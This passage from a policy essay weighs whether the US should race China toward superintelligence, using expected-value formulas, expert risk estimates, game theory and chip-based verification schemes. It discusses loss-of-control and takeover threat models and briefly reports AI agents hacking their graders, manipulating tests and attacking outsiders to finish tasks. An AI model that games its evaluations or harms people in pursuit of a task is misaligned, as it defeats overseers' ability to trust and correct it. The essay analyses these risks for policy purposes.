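| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.57 | A |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | A, barely |

A careful rival is a slightly better leader than a home country with a 50% chance of losing control of AI. If the home country's risk is only 10%, its better values easily outweigh the rival's extra care.

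Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is at least as high as in the bottom row. In that row, the home country's lead is better than the rival's by only 0.02, so choosing between them achieves almost nothing. Lowering the rival's risk from 95% to 90% would achieve more, because it would raise the value of the rival's lead to 0.06, above that of the home country's.

The argument therefore rests mainly on p, and its supporters come close to admitting this. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another online answer, considers a technology with a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It grants that some country might be reckless enough to try it. Its prediction that countries will support a ban rests on the belief that the real odds are far worse.

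The result also depends on how much someone values survival by itself. A person who thinks people can eventually recover from almost any bad government might set v_B at 0.95. Even with risks of 10% and 5%, the careful rival then comes out slightly ahead, 0.9025 to 0.90.

A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues uses a similar measure called "enmity", which is how bad a competitor thinks a rival's victory would be compared with disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means 40% as bad as disaster. This corresponds to setting v_B at 0.6. Enmity in the 2016 model cannot go above 1, so the model leaves out anyone who thinks a rival's victory would be worse than extinction.

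### What the numbers imply about racing

The formula gives Americans little reason to hand the lead to China. There is no good public evidence that China is much more careful, and if the risks are equal, the country with the better values always scores higher. The formula is more useful for judging whether to race.

Suppose an American values success at 1 if the US leads and 0.6 if China leads, and values failure at 0. Suppose also that if both countries developed AI carefully, the US would have an even chance of leading, and the risk of failure would be 5% whoever led. Success would be worth 0.8 on average, so a 95% chance of it would be worth 0.76. Now suppose that racing would raise America's chance of leading to 80%. Success would then be worth 0.92 on average, so racing would be the better choice only if the risk stayed below about 17%. Even an American with this strong preference for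 a US lead should therefore refuse to race if racing would raise the risk to 25%.

The risk of losing control of AI may well be highest when winning the race matters most. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that people who want to race assume superintelligence would overpower the armed forces of a superpower. If so, it could also overpower the country that built it. The paper adds that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which in theory is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. An American official who fears that China could use superintelligence as a decisive weapon therefore can't consistently assume that the United States could manage its own.

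Racing could also lead to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that rivals would automate decisions about nuclear weapons, misjudge each other's strength, or attack for fear of falling behind. They note that the Soviet Union built "dead hand", a partly automatic system for launching its missiles. A calculation that counts only loss of control therefore makes racing look safer than it is.

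### How far estimates of the danger differ

Informed people disagree widely about p. Personal estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from close to zero to nearly 100%. In Greenberg's interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave a range that depends on the day.

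Surveys produce lower estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. In mid-2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

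| Who | What they estimated | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom", no date | 99.99% | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | "Doom", no date | Over 95% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Malo Bourgon | Superintelligence "goes really poorly" | About 25% to 75% | Greenberg |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | 10% to 20% | Axios |
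| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | "Doom", no date | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

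These people are not all estimating the same thing. Christiano's often-quoted 46%, from 2023, was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and only that figure corresponds to p.

Most estimates also include the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, whereas p assumes that somebody does. If someone sees a 5% chance of losing control this century and a 50% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence by then, their p is 10%. This partly explains why Christiano's old estimate of 22% sounds much less gloomy than his view that we should expect to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment. He has also become more worried, and now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term",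 according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. People who came to a Harvard event about AI and existential risk gave an average of 50.5% before it began, three times the researchers' average. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, tend to give low numbers. In a 2022 tournament, their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. But the superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions about ordinary politics and economics over a year or two, so it is limited evidence about an unprecedented technology, and the AI experts have no record on this question either.

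We learn little about p from the fact that some researchers worry more about other harms or think the existential threat gets too much attention. A researcher can worry most about fraud because it is happening now and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that the existential threat was not their main concern about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that speculation about the future distracts from present harms such as discrimination. More than half the researchers in a recent survey want to slow or stop frontier AI, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

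### If the danger is small

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures such as Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. Hinton largely agrees, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". But the lack of data is no reason to assume that p is small, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence that people could lose control of.

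Present models are a poor guide too. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they could not cause humanity to lose control, and Common Dreams reports that Hubinger himself says the risk from them "is low". The July break-ins showed that models will sometimes attack outsiders to complete a task, but not whether engineers can correct this behaviour in much cleverer models.

AI may also improve itself more slowly than the pessimists fear. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, grants that some AI systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, but says this does not demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". That is correct, though companies do report that AI is speeding up their research. Slower progress would give people more time to notice mistakes, which should lower p, but a superintelligence that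 took twenty years to build could still have the wrong goals.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think the risk depends heavily on speed, and put it five times as high if AI matches the best humans at nearly everything by 2030. Three months after they answered, AI solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, so the higher figure now looks more relevant.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues assume in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They chose this figure because typical estimates of the risk of extinction are around 5%, but researchers consider other permanent disasters more likely. In the example above, racing is worthwhile if the risk is below about 17%, so their figure would narrowly favour a race and Amodei's 25% would clearly count against one. People who agree about China can therefore still reasonably disagree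 about whether to race or proceed carefully.

But people can support expensive precautions without thinking that disaster is likely. US nuclear regulators want the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to be below about one in 10,000 a year, even though such an accident would usually kill few people or none. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

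Some people with national security experience react similarly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) summarises a survey of 111 of them, including former senior officials and retired generals or admirals. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The sample is small, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, supported the survey. Still, one would expect people with this background to care about losing to China.

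### If tyranny would be worse than extinction

Everything so far assumes that life under a victorious rival would be better than no life. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction must make v_B negative, and the results change completely.

Suppose v_B is −0.5. A careful rival with a 10% risk of losing control is then worth −0.45, while a reckless home country with a 99% risk is worth 0.01. No amount of carelessness at home can make the rival preferable, so comparing the risks no longer matters.

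Disturbingly, if the rival's risk of an accident that kills everyone rises from 10% to 90%, the value of its lead improves from −0.45 to −0.05, because the accident would prevent the tyranny. An American who really believed that tyranny is worse than extinction should oppose sharing safety research with China, and might even want to sabotage Chinese safety work.

Few people's preferences seem to fit that conclusion. Most people under harsh governments still want themselves and their children to live, and most of China's 1.4 billion people would surely reject the idea that their lives are worse than nothing. But past tyrannies ended, and AI might let one last forever or inflict more suffering than any earlier ruler could. A modest chance of such a terrible outcome could outweigh the better ones. If v_B has a 90% chance of being 0.6 and a 10% chance of being −5, its average is 0.04, barely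 better than extinction.

The same doubt applies to the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that rapid AI progress would turn at least two of the eight largest democracies authoritarian by 2040. The US is one of the eight, so Americans who fear permanent tyranny should also give v_A a wide range.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, they have a good reply to the fear of tyranny. A dictator cannot rule the world through an AI that ignores instructions, so it is hard to fear AI tyranny while believing that nobody will learn to control AI. With a 95% risk of losing control, even a rival whose leadership is valued at −0.5 contributes only −0.025 to the total, because who leads matters only in the remaining 5% of cases.

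A negative v_B is a strong objection to stopping while the rival continues, but no objection to both countries stopping, because if neither builds a superintelligence, neither can use one to rule the world. Someone who fears Chinese tyranny more than extinction has at least as much reason as anyone else to want a halt that covers China.

### If engineers learn to control AI in time

Nobody can control a superintelligence yet, but someone may be able to by the time one arrives. The companies hope to use increasingly capable AI to do the alignment research that people have not managed. Bourgon says many policymakers think this plan sounds crazy when he explains it. It may be less crazy than it sounds, since checking a proposed solution is often easier than finding one. But checking is harder when the system proposing the solution knows more than the person checking and may have the wrong goals.

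Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers would have to keep control of a superintelligence on the first attempt, because they could not learn from a failure and try again, as a rocket company can after losing several rockets. A method that worked on weaker models might fail on the first one strong enough to resist correction.

This problem is serious, but people can make progress on it. If safety research lowers p over time, what matters is how quickly it does so compared with how quickly AI's abilities grow. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter from AI companies' employees, takes this view and adds that the tools for a deliberate slowdown do not exist today. Its signatories need only believe that control may take longer to achieve than the race allows, not that it is impossible.

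A solution at one laboratory would not be enough either. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out that another company or country could still rush ahead without it. If five developers each built a superintelligence with an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 23%. The best Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, so several less careful developers would soon follow a careful leader.

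The leader might use its own superintelligence to stop them. That could lower the risk of extinction, but one government or company would then decide what everyone else was allowed to build. The leader's values would matter a great deal, which weakens the claim that control makes values irrelevant.

### The lives that delay could cost

A superintelligence that people could control might cure most diseases, and each year of delay would make those cures come too late for some people who need them. Bourgon says this weighs on him, and he thinks building such a superintelligence would be the best thing humanity could do for its future. He also wants to keep present chatbots, self-driving cars and specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A ban limited to general models more capable than today's would therefore give up only some of AI's benefits.

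About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the people alive. If a controlled superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean failing to prevent about that many deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about seven points.

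Someone who puts the risk at 25% would gladly accept a ten-year delay for a large improvement in safety, but at 5% they would refuse even if the delay removed the danger completely. Counting future generations makes the case for caution much stronger, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a short delay would harm them little.

The objection about lost lives is weak against a pause of a year or two but considerable against a ban that lasts for most of a century. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that 80 years without superintelligence might be enough to prepare for it, and nearly everyone alive today would die in that time.

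Bans can also outlast their reasons. Bourgon himself calls the long slowdown in nuclear power "kind of a tragedy", because public fear went well beyond the actual risk and the world gave up a great deal of clean electricity. A halt on AI would need an agreed way to end, or it too could last longer than it should.

### Who would enforce a ban

Stopping everyone would require some countries to watch the others and punish cheating. Miotti suggests that members of a treaty use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders. Yudkowsky and Soares add that military force may be necessary, and cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

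Iran's government would probably not find that precedent reassuring, nor would anyone who remembers 2003, when the US and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. A country that can bomb a data centre on suspicion has great power over its rivals even if it never builds a superintelligence, and it may be tempted to suspect countries it already dislikes.

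If the US and China jointly stopped everyone else, they would still have their own chips and engineers, so other countries would have to trust both not to restart their programmes in secret. Those countries would also want to know that the two would share the benefits of the AI that remained legal and not use the ban to protect their own companies from competition.

Surveillance inside each country is another worry. Bourgon does not want an "international police state", and thinks a shared sense of danger could make much of this surveillance unnecessary. His example is editing human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. Thousands of scientists could do this, but a strong taboo stops nearly all of them from trying. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced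 him to three years in prison.

The example shows that China will sometimes punish its own citizens for breaking a rule that foreigners also care about. But this rule was easy to keep because edited babies offered Beijing no military advantage. A ban on superintelligence would require both governments to give up something they may believe would make them far stronger, and a secret programme could be much harder to notice than a scientist who announces his results at a conference.

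People who put survival first still have to trust somebody. Americans and Chinese citizens would each have to believe that the other government would keep a promise not to build a superintelligence, or that someone would catch it in time if it tried. They would not have to believe that the other country's leader would use one kindly.

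## Working out how much trust an agreement needs

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's main objection to slowing AI development is that China would not slow down too. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The administration flatly rejected the companies' calls for a slower pace for the same reason, though Bessent was willing to discuss "shared risks" with Beijing (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). The dialogue he outlined in November includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

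Beijing has the opposite suspicion. The *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI, according to *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The charge had some basis, because Amodei also urged Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese official could reasonably expect a slowdown on those terms to keep China in second place.

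Each side predicts that the other will keep racing, and it helps to ask what each would do if it were wrong. If American officials learned for certain that China had stopped, they might stop too, or they might use the chance to race ahead. If they would race ahead, China's behaviour is not their real reason for racing.

### Two games that look alike

In game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, though both would prefer that the deal held. In an assurance game, each side prefers to keep the deal if it expects the other to do so.

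Suppose each country must either restrain its AI developers or let them race, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives illustrative scores for one country's results.

| This country's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in an assurance game, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, racing is always the better choice. A country gets 5 instead of 4 by racing when its rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 when its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each. If racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it built, a country does best by copying its rival. Neither country then has a reason to change course on its own, whether both are showing restraint or both are racing.

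Distrustful countries race in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so the present race does not show which game the United States and China are playing. Bessent's argument fits either one. But proof that China had stopped would persuade the United States to stop too in an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would only make racing more tempting.

In an assurance game, a country can work out how much trust it needs. Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. Restraint is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is better when 4q > 2 + q, which means q > 2/3. A country can therefore rationally hold back even if it thinks there is almost a one-in-three chance that its rival will cheat.

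Early warning reduces the trust an agreement needs. If a country would quickly notice that its rival was racing, and could restart its own programme, its worst result might be 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4q + 1.5(1 − q), which beats racing when q > 1/3. Misplaced trust does less harm, even if the rival is no more honest than before. A restart is realistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI paused training after the July accidents and had largely resumed it by September.

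Other changes to the assurance game can have large effects too:

| Change to the assurance game | Chance of the other restraining must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Early warning raises the worst result to 1.5 | 33% |
| Restraining while the other races is a disaster, scored at −10 | 92% |
| Joint restraint keeps this country in second place and pays only 3.5 | 80% |
| Joint restraint pays less than 3 | No chance is high enough |

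The row with the −10 represents Bessent's fear of a Chinese victory. He could still accept an agreement, but only with about 92% confidence in China, which few American officials have. The last two rows represent China's complaint about chips. If a slowdown would keep China behind, Beijing might refuse it even if it fully trusted Washington.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins". This sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma, because it treats victory as a prize in itself. Such remarks also affect the other side's estimates. When American leaders say they won't slow down, Chinese planners have more reason to race, which then seems to prove the Americans right.

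### Making cheating unprofitable

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that cheats on a partner that keeps its word gets 5 instead of 4, a gain of 1. A penalty deters cheating only when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 1. If the penalty is 2, the other side must catch more than half of all cheating. If the penalty is 10, catching slightly more than a tenth is enough.

A penalty does not remove the need for trust, however. If it lowers a lone cheater's payoff by 2 on average, the payoff from racing alone falls to 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes the original assurance game. Each country must again be more than two-thirds confident in the other.

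No court can fine a superpower, so much of the penalty for cheating would probably be the other country's return to racing. Suppose the payoffs arrive every month for a year. If both countries keep the deal, each gets 4 a month, or 48 in total. A cheater gets 5 a month until the other country notices and 2 a month after that, so it gets more than 48 only if it hides the cheating for more than eight months.

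That calculation fails if a head start of a few months would be permanent, as it might be if recursive self-improvement were very fast. The threat to resume racing would then be ineffective, because it would be too late to catch up. This is a good reason to negotiate before AI reaches that point, even though the danger will be less obvious to politicians then.

The history of nuclear testing shows both the weakness and the value of promises. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed after preparing in secret, and the United States followed within weeks. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and the three countries signed a treaty banning such tests that August. The treaty lasted, but it was easy to keep because atmospheric tests were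 hard to hide and all three countries could go on testing underground. A limit on AI research would be harder to check, and countries might have to give up more to obey it.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the two countries are in an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

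If both are true, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might steal the results, which would erase the American lead, or attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would not be in a race with China. The Americans might hide the project, but the huge data centres it would need are hard to conceal. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to be careful.

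Even a country that avoided war might lose control of its superintelligence. If it kept control, the few people in charge could more easily stage a coup, because they would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. This might happen in the United States even if it had sought victory to protect its democracy.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining while the other races. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the other country restrains is above one in nine. They conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

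But another of their examples shows a rational country racing. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China controls the system. It goes ahead because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would also hold back.

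In the example, the confidence a country needs in the other equals 100% minus the risk it sees in its own project. Someone who shares Eliezer Yudkowsky's risk estimate of over 95% needs less than 5% confidence in China. Amodei's estimate of 25% requires 75% confidence, and the AI researchers' median of 5% requires 95%. These results are rough because the estimates do not all measure exactly the same risk. Still, people who disagree about whether China can be trusted enough for a deal may really be disagreeing about how dangerous American AI is.

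*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage. Bessent reportedly believes this, so the paper's argument is strong against him. It is weaker against someone who expects superintelligence to bring only an ordinary military advantage or large profits. If that person is right, China would have less reason to attack a project to build it, and the builders would have less reason to fear their own success. They might still lose control of the superintelligence, but the case for restraint would rest on that danger alone.

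The assumption that governments are well informed is also doubtful. Trump has called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and told a conference in September that robots would not take over the world. By the simple rule, a president who sees no risk in American AI would need to trust China completely before holding back. Katzke and Futerman can fairly reply that they only borrow this assumption from people who want to race. But showing that racing is irrational will not stop a government that races because it is badly informed.

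A third premise has held up poorly. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to play little part in the economy until it succeeded. Companies across the industry now use AI to help build its successors, as Amodei notes, and the models doing that work are closely related to the ones businesses use every day. An inspector would therefore find it harder to tell a dangerous project from normal business, and without early warning each side needs to trust the other more.

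### Companies, other countries and mistaken leaders

In the table, each country makes one choice, but in the United States several companies make their own. About two weeks after saying that America could not pause, Bessent said the AI laboratories "can slow down any time they want to", according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, likewise told companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down.

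One company can slow down without much changing the national pace, so Bessent's two statements do not quite contradict each other. But if all the leading laboratories took his advice, the country would slow down, which he says is impossible. He presumably expects at least one to keep going. If five companies each had a 90% chance of restraining themselves, and decided independently, there would be a 59% chance that all five did, so Beijing could trust each American company fairly well and still not trust the country enough for an agreement.

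A government that can give all its companies the same order is a more reliable partner in this respect. China's leaders can do that more easily, but the White House also has considerable power, as it showed in June when it took two Anthropic models off the market.

Lawsuits can also make racing less attractive, and they do not depend on what China does. Bessent refused to give AI companies a "liability shield", and Sacks argued that they face large claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Sacks meant this as a criticism of their motives, but a company that slows down for fear of being sued is still more careful. But the incentive is weak against the worst disasters, because nobody could sue after human extinction and a company cannot lose more than it owns.

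Countries outside an agreement complicate it. France, for example, had not joined the pause in nuclear testing and exploded its first bomb in 1960. The United States and China have about 82% of the computing power installed since 2022, so no third country is likely to overtake them during a short slowdown. The risk is greater in a slowdown of many years, particularly if other countries can start from open-weight or stolen models.

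Leaders can also mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma. If a president thinks racing alone is worth 5 when it is really worth 3, inspections of the other country won't change his mind, but evidence about the danger might. The White House became more willing to restrict models after seeing what Mythos could do. Sharing evidence from accidents could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if neither government became more honest.

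### Four arrangements and the trust they need

Governments can choose an arrangement to suit the trust they have. These four range from a promise to slow down later to a threat of attack:

| Arrangement | What each government must rely on | What could happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed warning signs | The other will report a sign and then slow down | It learns too late that a dangerous project has gone ahead |
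| Pacing that starts at home | Its own companies at first, its rival later | Its lead shrinks or disappears |
| A negotiated slowdown | The other will hold back for as long as the deal lasts | A secret project gets far ahead |
| Threatened sabotage | The other will back down or keep its response limited | War |

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who chaired the risk group of an international anti-money-laundering body, proposes the arrangement based on warning signs. The two governments would negotiate when to slow AI development, rather than how fast to pursue it. They could do this without agreeing about censorship, privacy or military AI, because neither gains from a system that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

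The warning signs might include AI doing much more AI research on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing. They might also include rapid progress toward dangerous biological or hacking skills, and methods that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing. If the agreed signs showed that AI was likely to reach a dangerous ability before safeguards were ready, developers would slow or stop specified kinds of work before that happened.

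This arrangement needs little trust at the start because nobody has to slow down yet. Agreeing to stop if AI starts to take over could appeal even to a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary, because he would expect never to have to stop.

The trust becomes necessary later, when the signs appear. Most would appear first inside a company's laboratory, just as the company seemed close to a breakthrough. Its government would have to report the sign to a rival and then give up the advantage. Officials would also argue about whether a sign had appeared. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system grading them, and AI already does a good deal of AI research, so a strict agreement might require an immediate slowdown. Negotiators could avoid that by setting the triggers higher, but they might set them too high to be useful.

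Wagman accepts that perfect checking is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and harmful enough to the cheater, that keeping the deal makes sense. Money-laundering rules work partly this way. The Financial Action Task Force, where Wagman worked, publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks become more wary of them. This pressure can influence Pakistan or Panama, but it would have much less effect on the United States or China.

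Amodei's plan for "pacing the frontier" begins with measures that do not depend on China. Pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. In the first stage, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. In the second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. In the third, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The stages can overlap.

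This order is sensible because Americans can start without waiting for China, and evaluators inside American companies would later have something to show Chinese negotiators. But the second stage can't add much time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The best Chinese models are only about three months behind, so if China kept its present pace, the democracies would lose their lead long before a year was up. They would have more time if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, but nobody has shown how much it does.

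Amodei would use chip controls to protect America's lead. The controls reduce how much America needs to trust China, because China would gain less by racing while America restrained itself. But they also make a joint slowdown less attractive to China. In the illustrative game, they might lower the trust America needs from 67% to 33% and raise the trust China needs from 67% to 80%. Since an agreement needs both countries, the controls could prevent one even if they make America more willing to agree. America could offer to relax some controls in return for restraint it could check, but it would then have less protection if China cheated.

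In November, Amodei developed the American part of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. The law would also pace frontier development in general and set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

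An American law would be better evidence for Beijing than a company's promise, because Chinese officials could read it and a new chief executive could not cancel it. It would also bind every company, including the one least willing to slow down. But Congress was divided on AI regulation in September and had no firm plans. Even if it passed a good law, Washington would still need another way to learn what Chinese laboratories were doing.

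The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has a proposal called "Plan A" that relies on governments agreeing to a slowdown. This demands more trust than warning signs do because both countries give something up from the beginning. Cheating may also become more tempting over time, since better chips and more efficient methods could let a secret project in the fifth year use far less equipment than one in the first. An agreement that is safe to keep at first might therefore need stricter checks each year.

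Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on fear instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each country would know this and so would not try.

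Neither government would have to believe the other's promises. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 4, but successful sabotage reduces the value of racing alone to 1. Racing alone is then worse on average than joint restraint if the chance of successful sabotage is above one in four. That chance is fairly easy to reach for two countries with large cyber forces, provided they can find the right project in time.

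The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman predict, much as Hendrycks and his colleagues do, that a country falling behind would attack, but they treat this as a reason not to race. A cyberattack or a small conventional strike may be especially tempting because leaders think they can contain it. The paper cites a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

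Even a small chance of war can make a threat of sabotage hard to believe. Suppose a country gets 0 if it does nothing while its rival wins and 2 if sabotage restores an even race, but both countries get −100 if sabotage leads to war. Sabotage is then worth trying only if the chance of war is below about 2%. A rival that thinks the chance is higher may ignore the threat because it doesn't expect sabotage. If it is wrong, the two countries could end up in the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

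Sabotage can also drive a project into hiding. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI developer could similarly spread its work over more sites or move its computers underground, which would make later warning signs harder to detect.

Nuclear deterrence benefits from a fairly clear line, because everyone would know if a country had launched its missiles. Nobody has drawn such a line between an ordinary AI project and a bid for dominance, and recursive self-improvement might gradually turn one into the other without any change visible from above. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Agreed warning signs would help even governments that did not trust each other to slow down, because each would know what the other might treat as a reason to attack.

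## Verifying compliance between countries that distrust each other

Two governments that expect each other to cheat can still make an agreement if each would detect cheating in time to respond. Verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, reduces the need for trust because it is easier to test whether a camera works than to judge whether Xi Jinping or Donald Trump will keep his word. Some trust is always necessary, because people have to build the instruments, let the inspectors in and act on what they find.

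### Turning a promise into a claim that inspectors can check

Nobody can verify a promise to "develop AI responsibly", because the two governments could disagree about what is responsible without either of them lying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) therefore examines how to turn such goals into concrete claims that an outsider can check. The paper is by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, including Jeffrey Ding, who criticized Anthropic's policy paper on China.

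A country might claim that no training run within its borders uses more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this cap in a draft treaty written at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas engineers can estimate the number of operations in advance.

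Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In training, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run at the cap would take one chip about 280,000 hours. The whole data centre could finish it in 28 hours.

Inspectors would first count the chips, check their serial numbers against the declaration and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would then have to find out what the chips had been used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the owner records every job and inspectors test whether the record is true. The 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. A forbidden run would use only about 4% of them, so the owner has to account for more than 96% before inspectors can rule one out.

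Inspectors can test the record by repeating some of the jobs and comparing the results. If all jobs were the same size, 4% of the entries were false, and repeating a false one always exposed it, 100 random repeats would have about a 98% chance of catching at least one. But a cheater who spread the run over a year could hide it in about 0.3% of the work. The same 100 repeats would then have only about a 27% chance of catching one, and inspectors would need more than 900 repeats to reach 95%.

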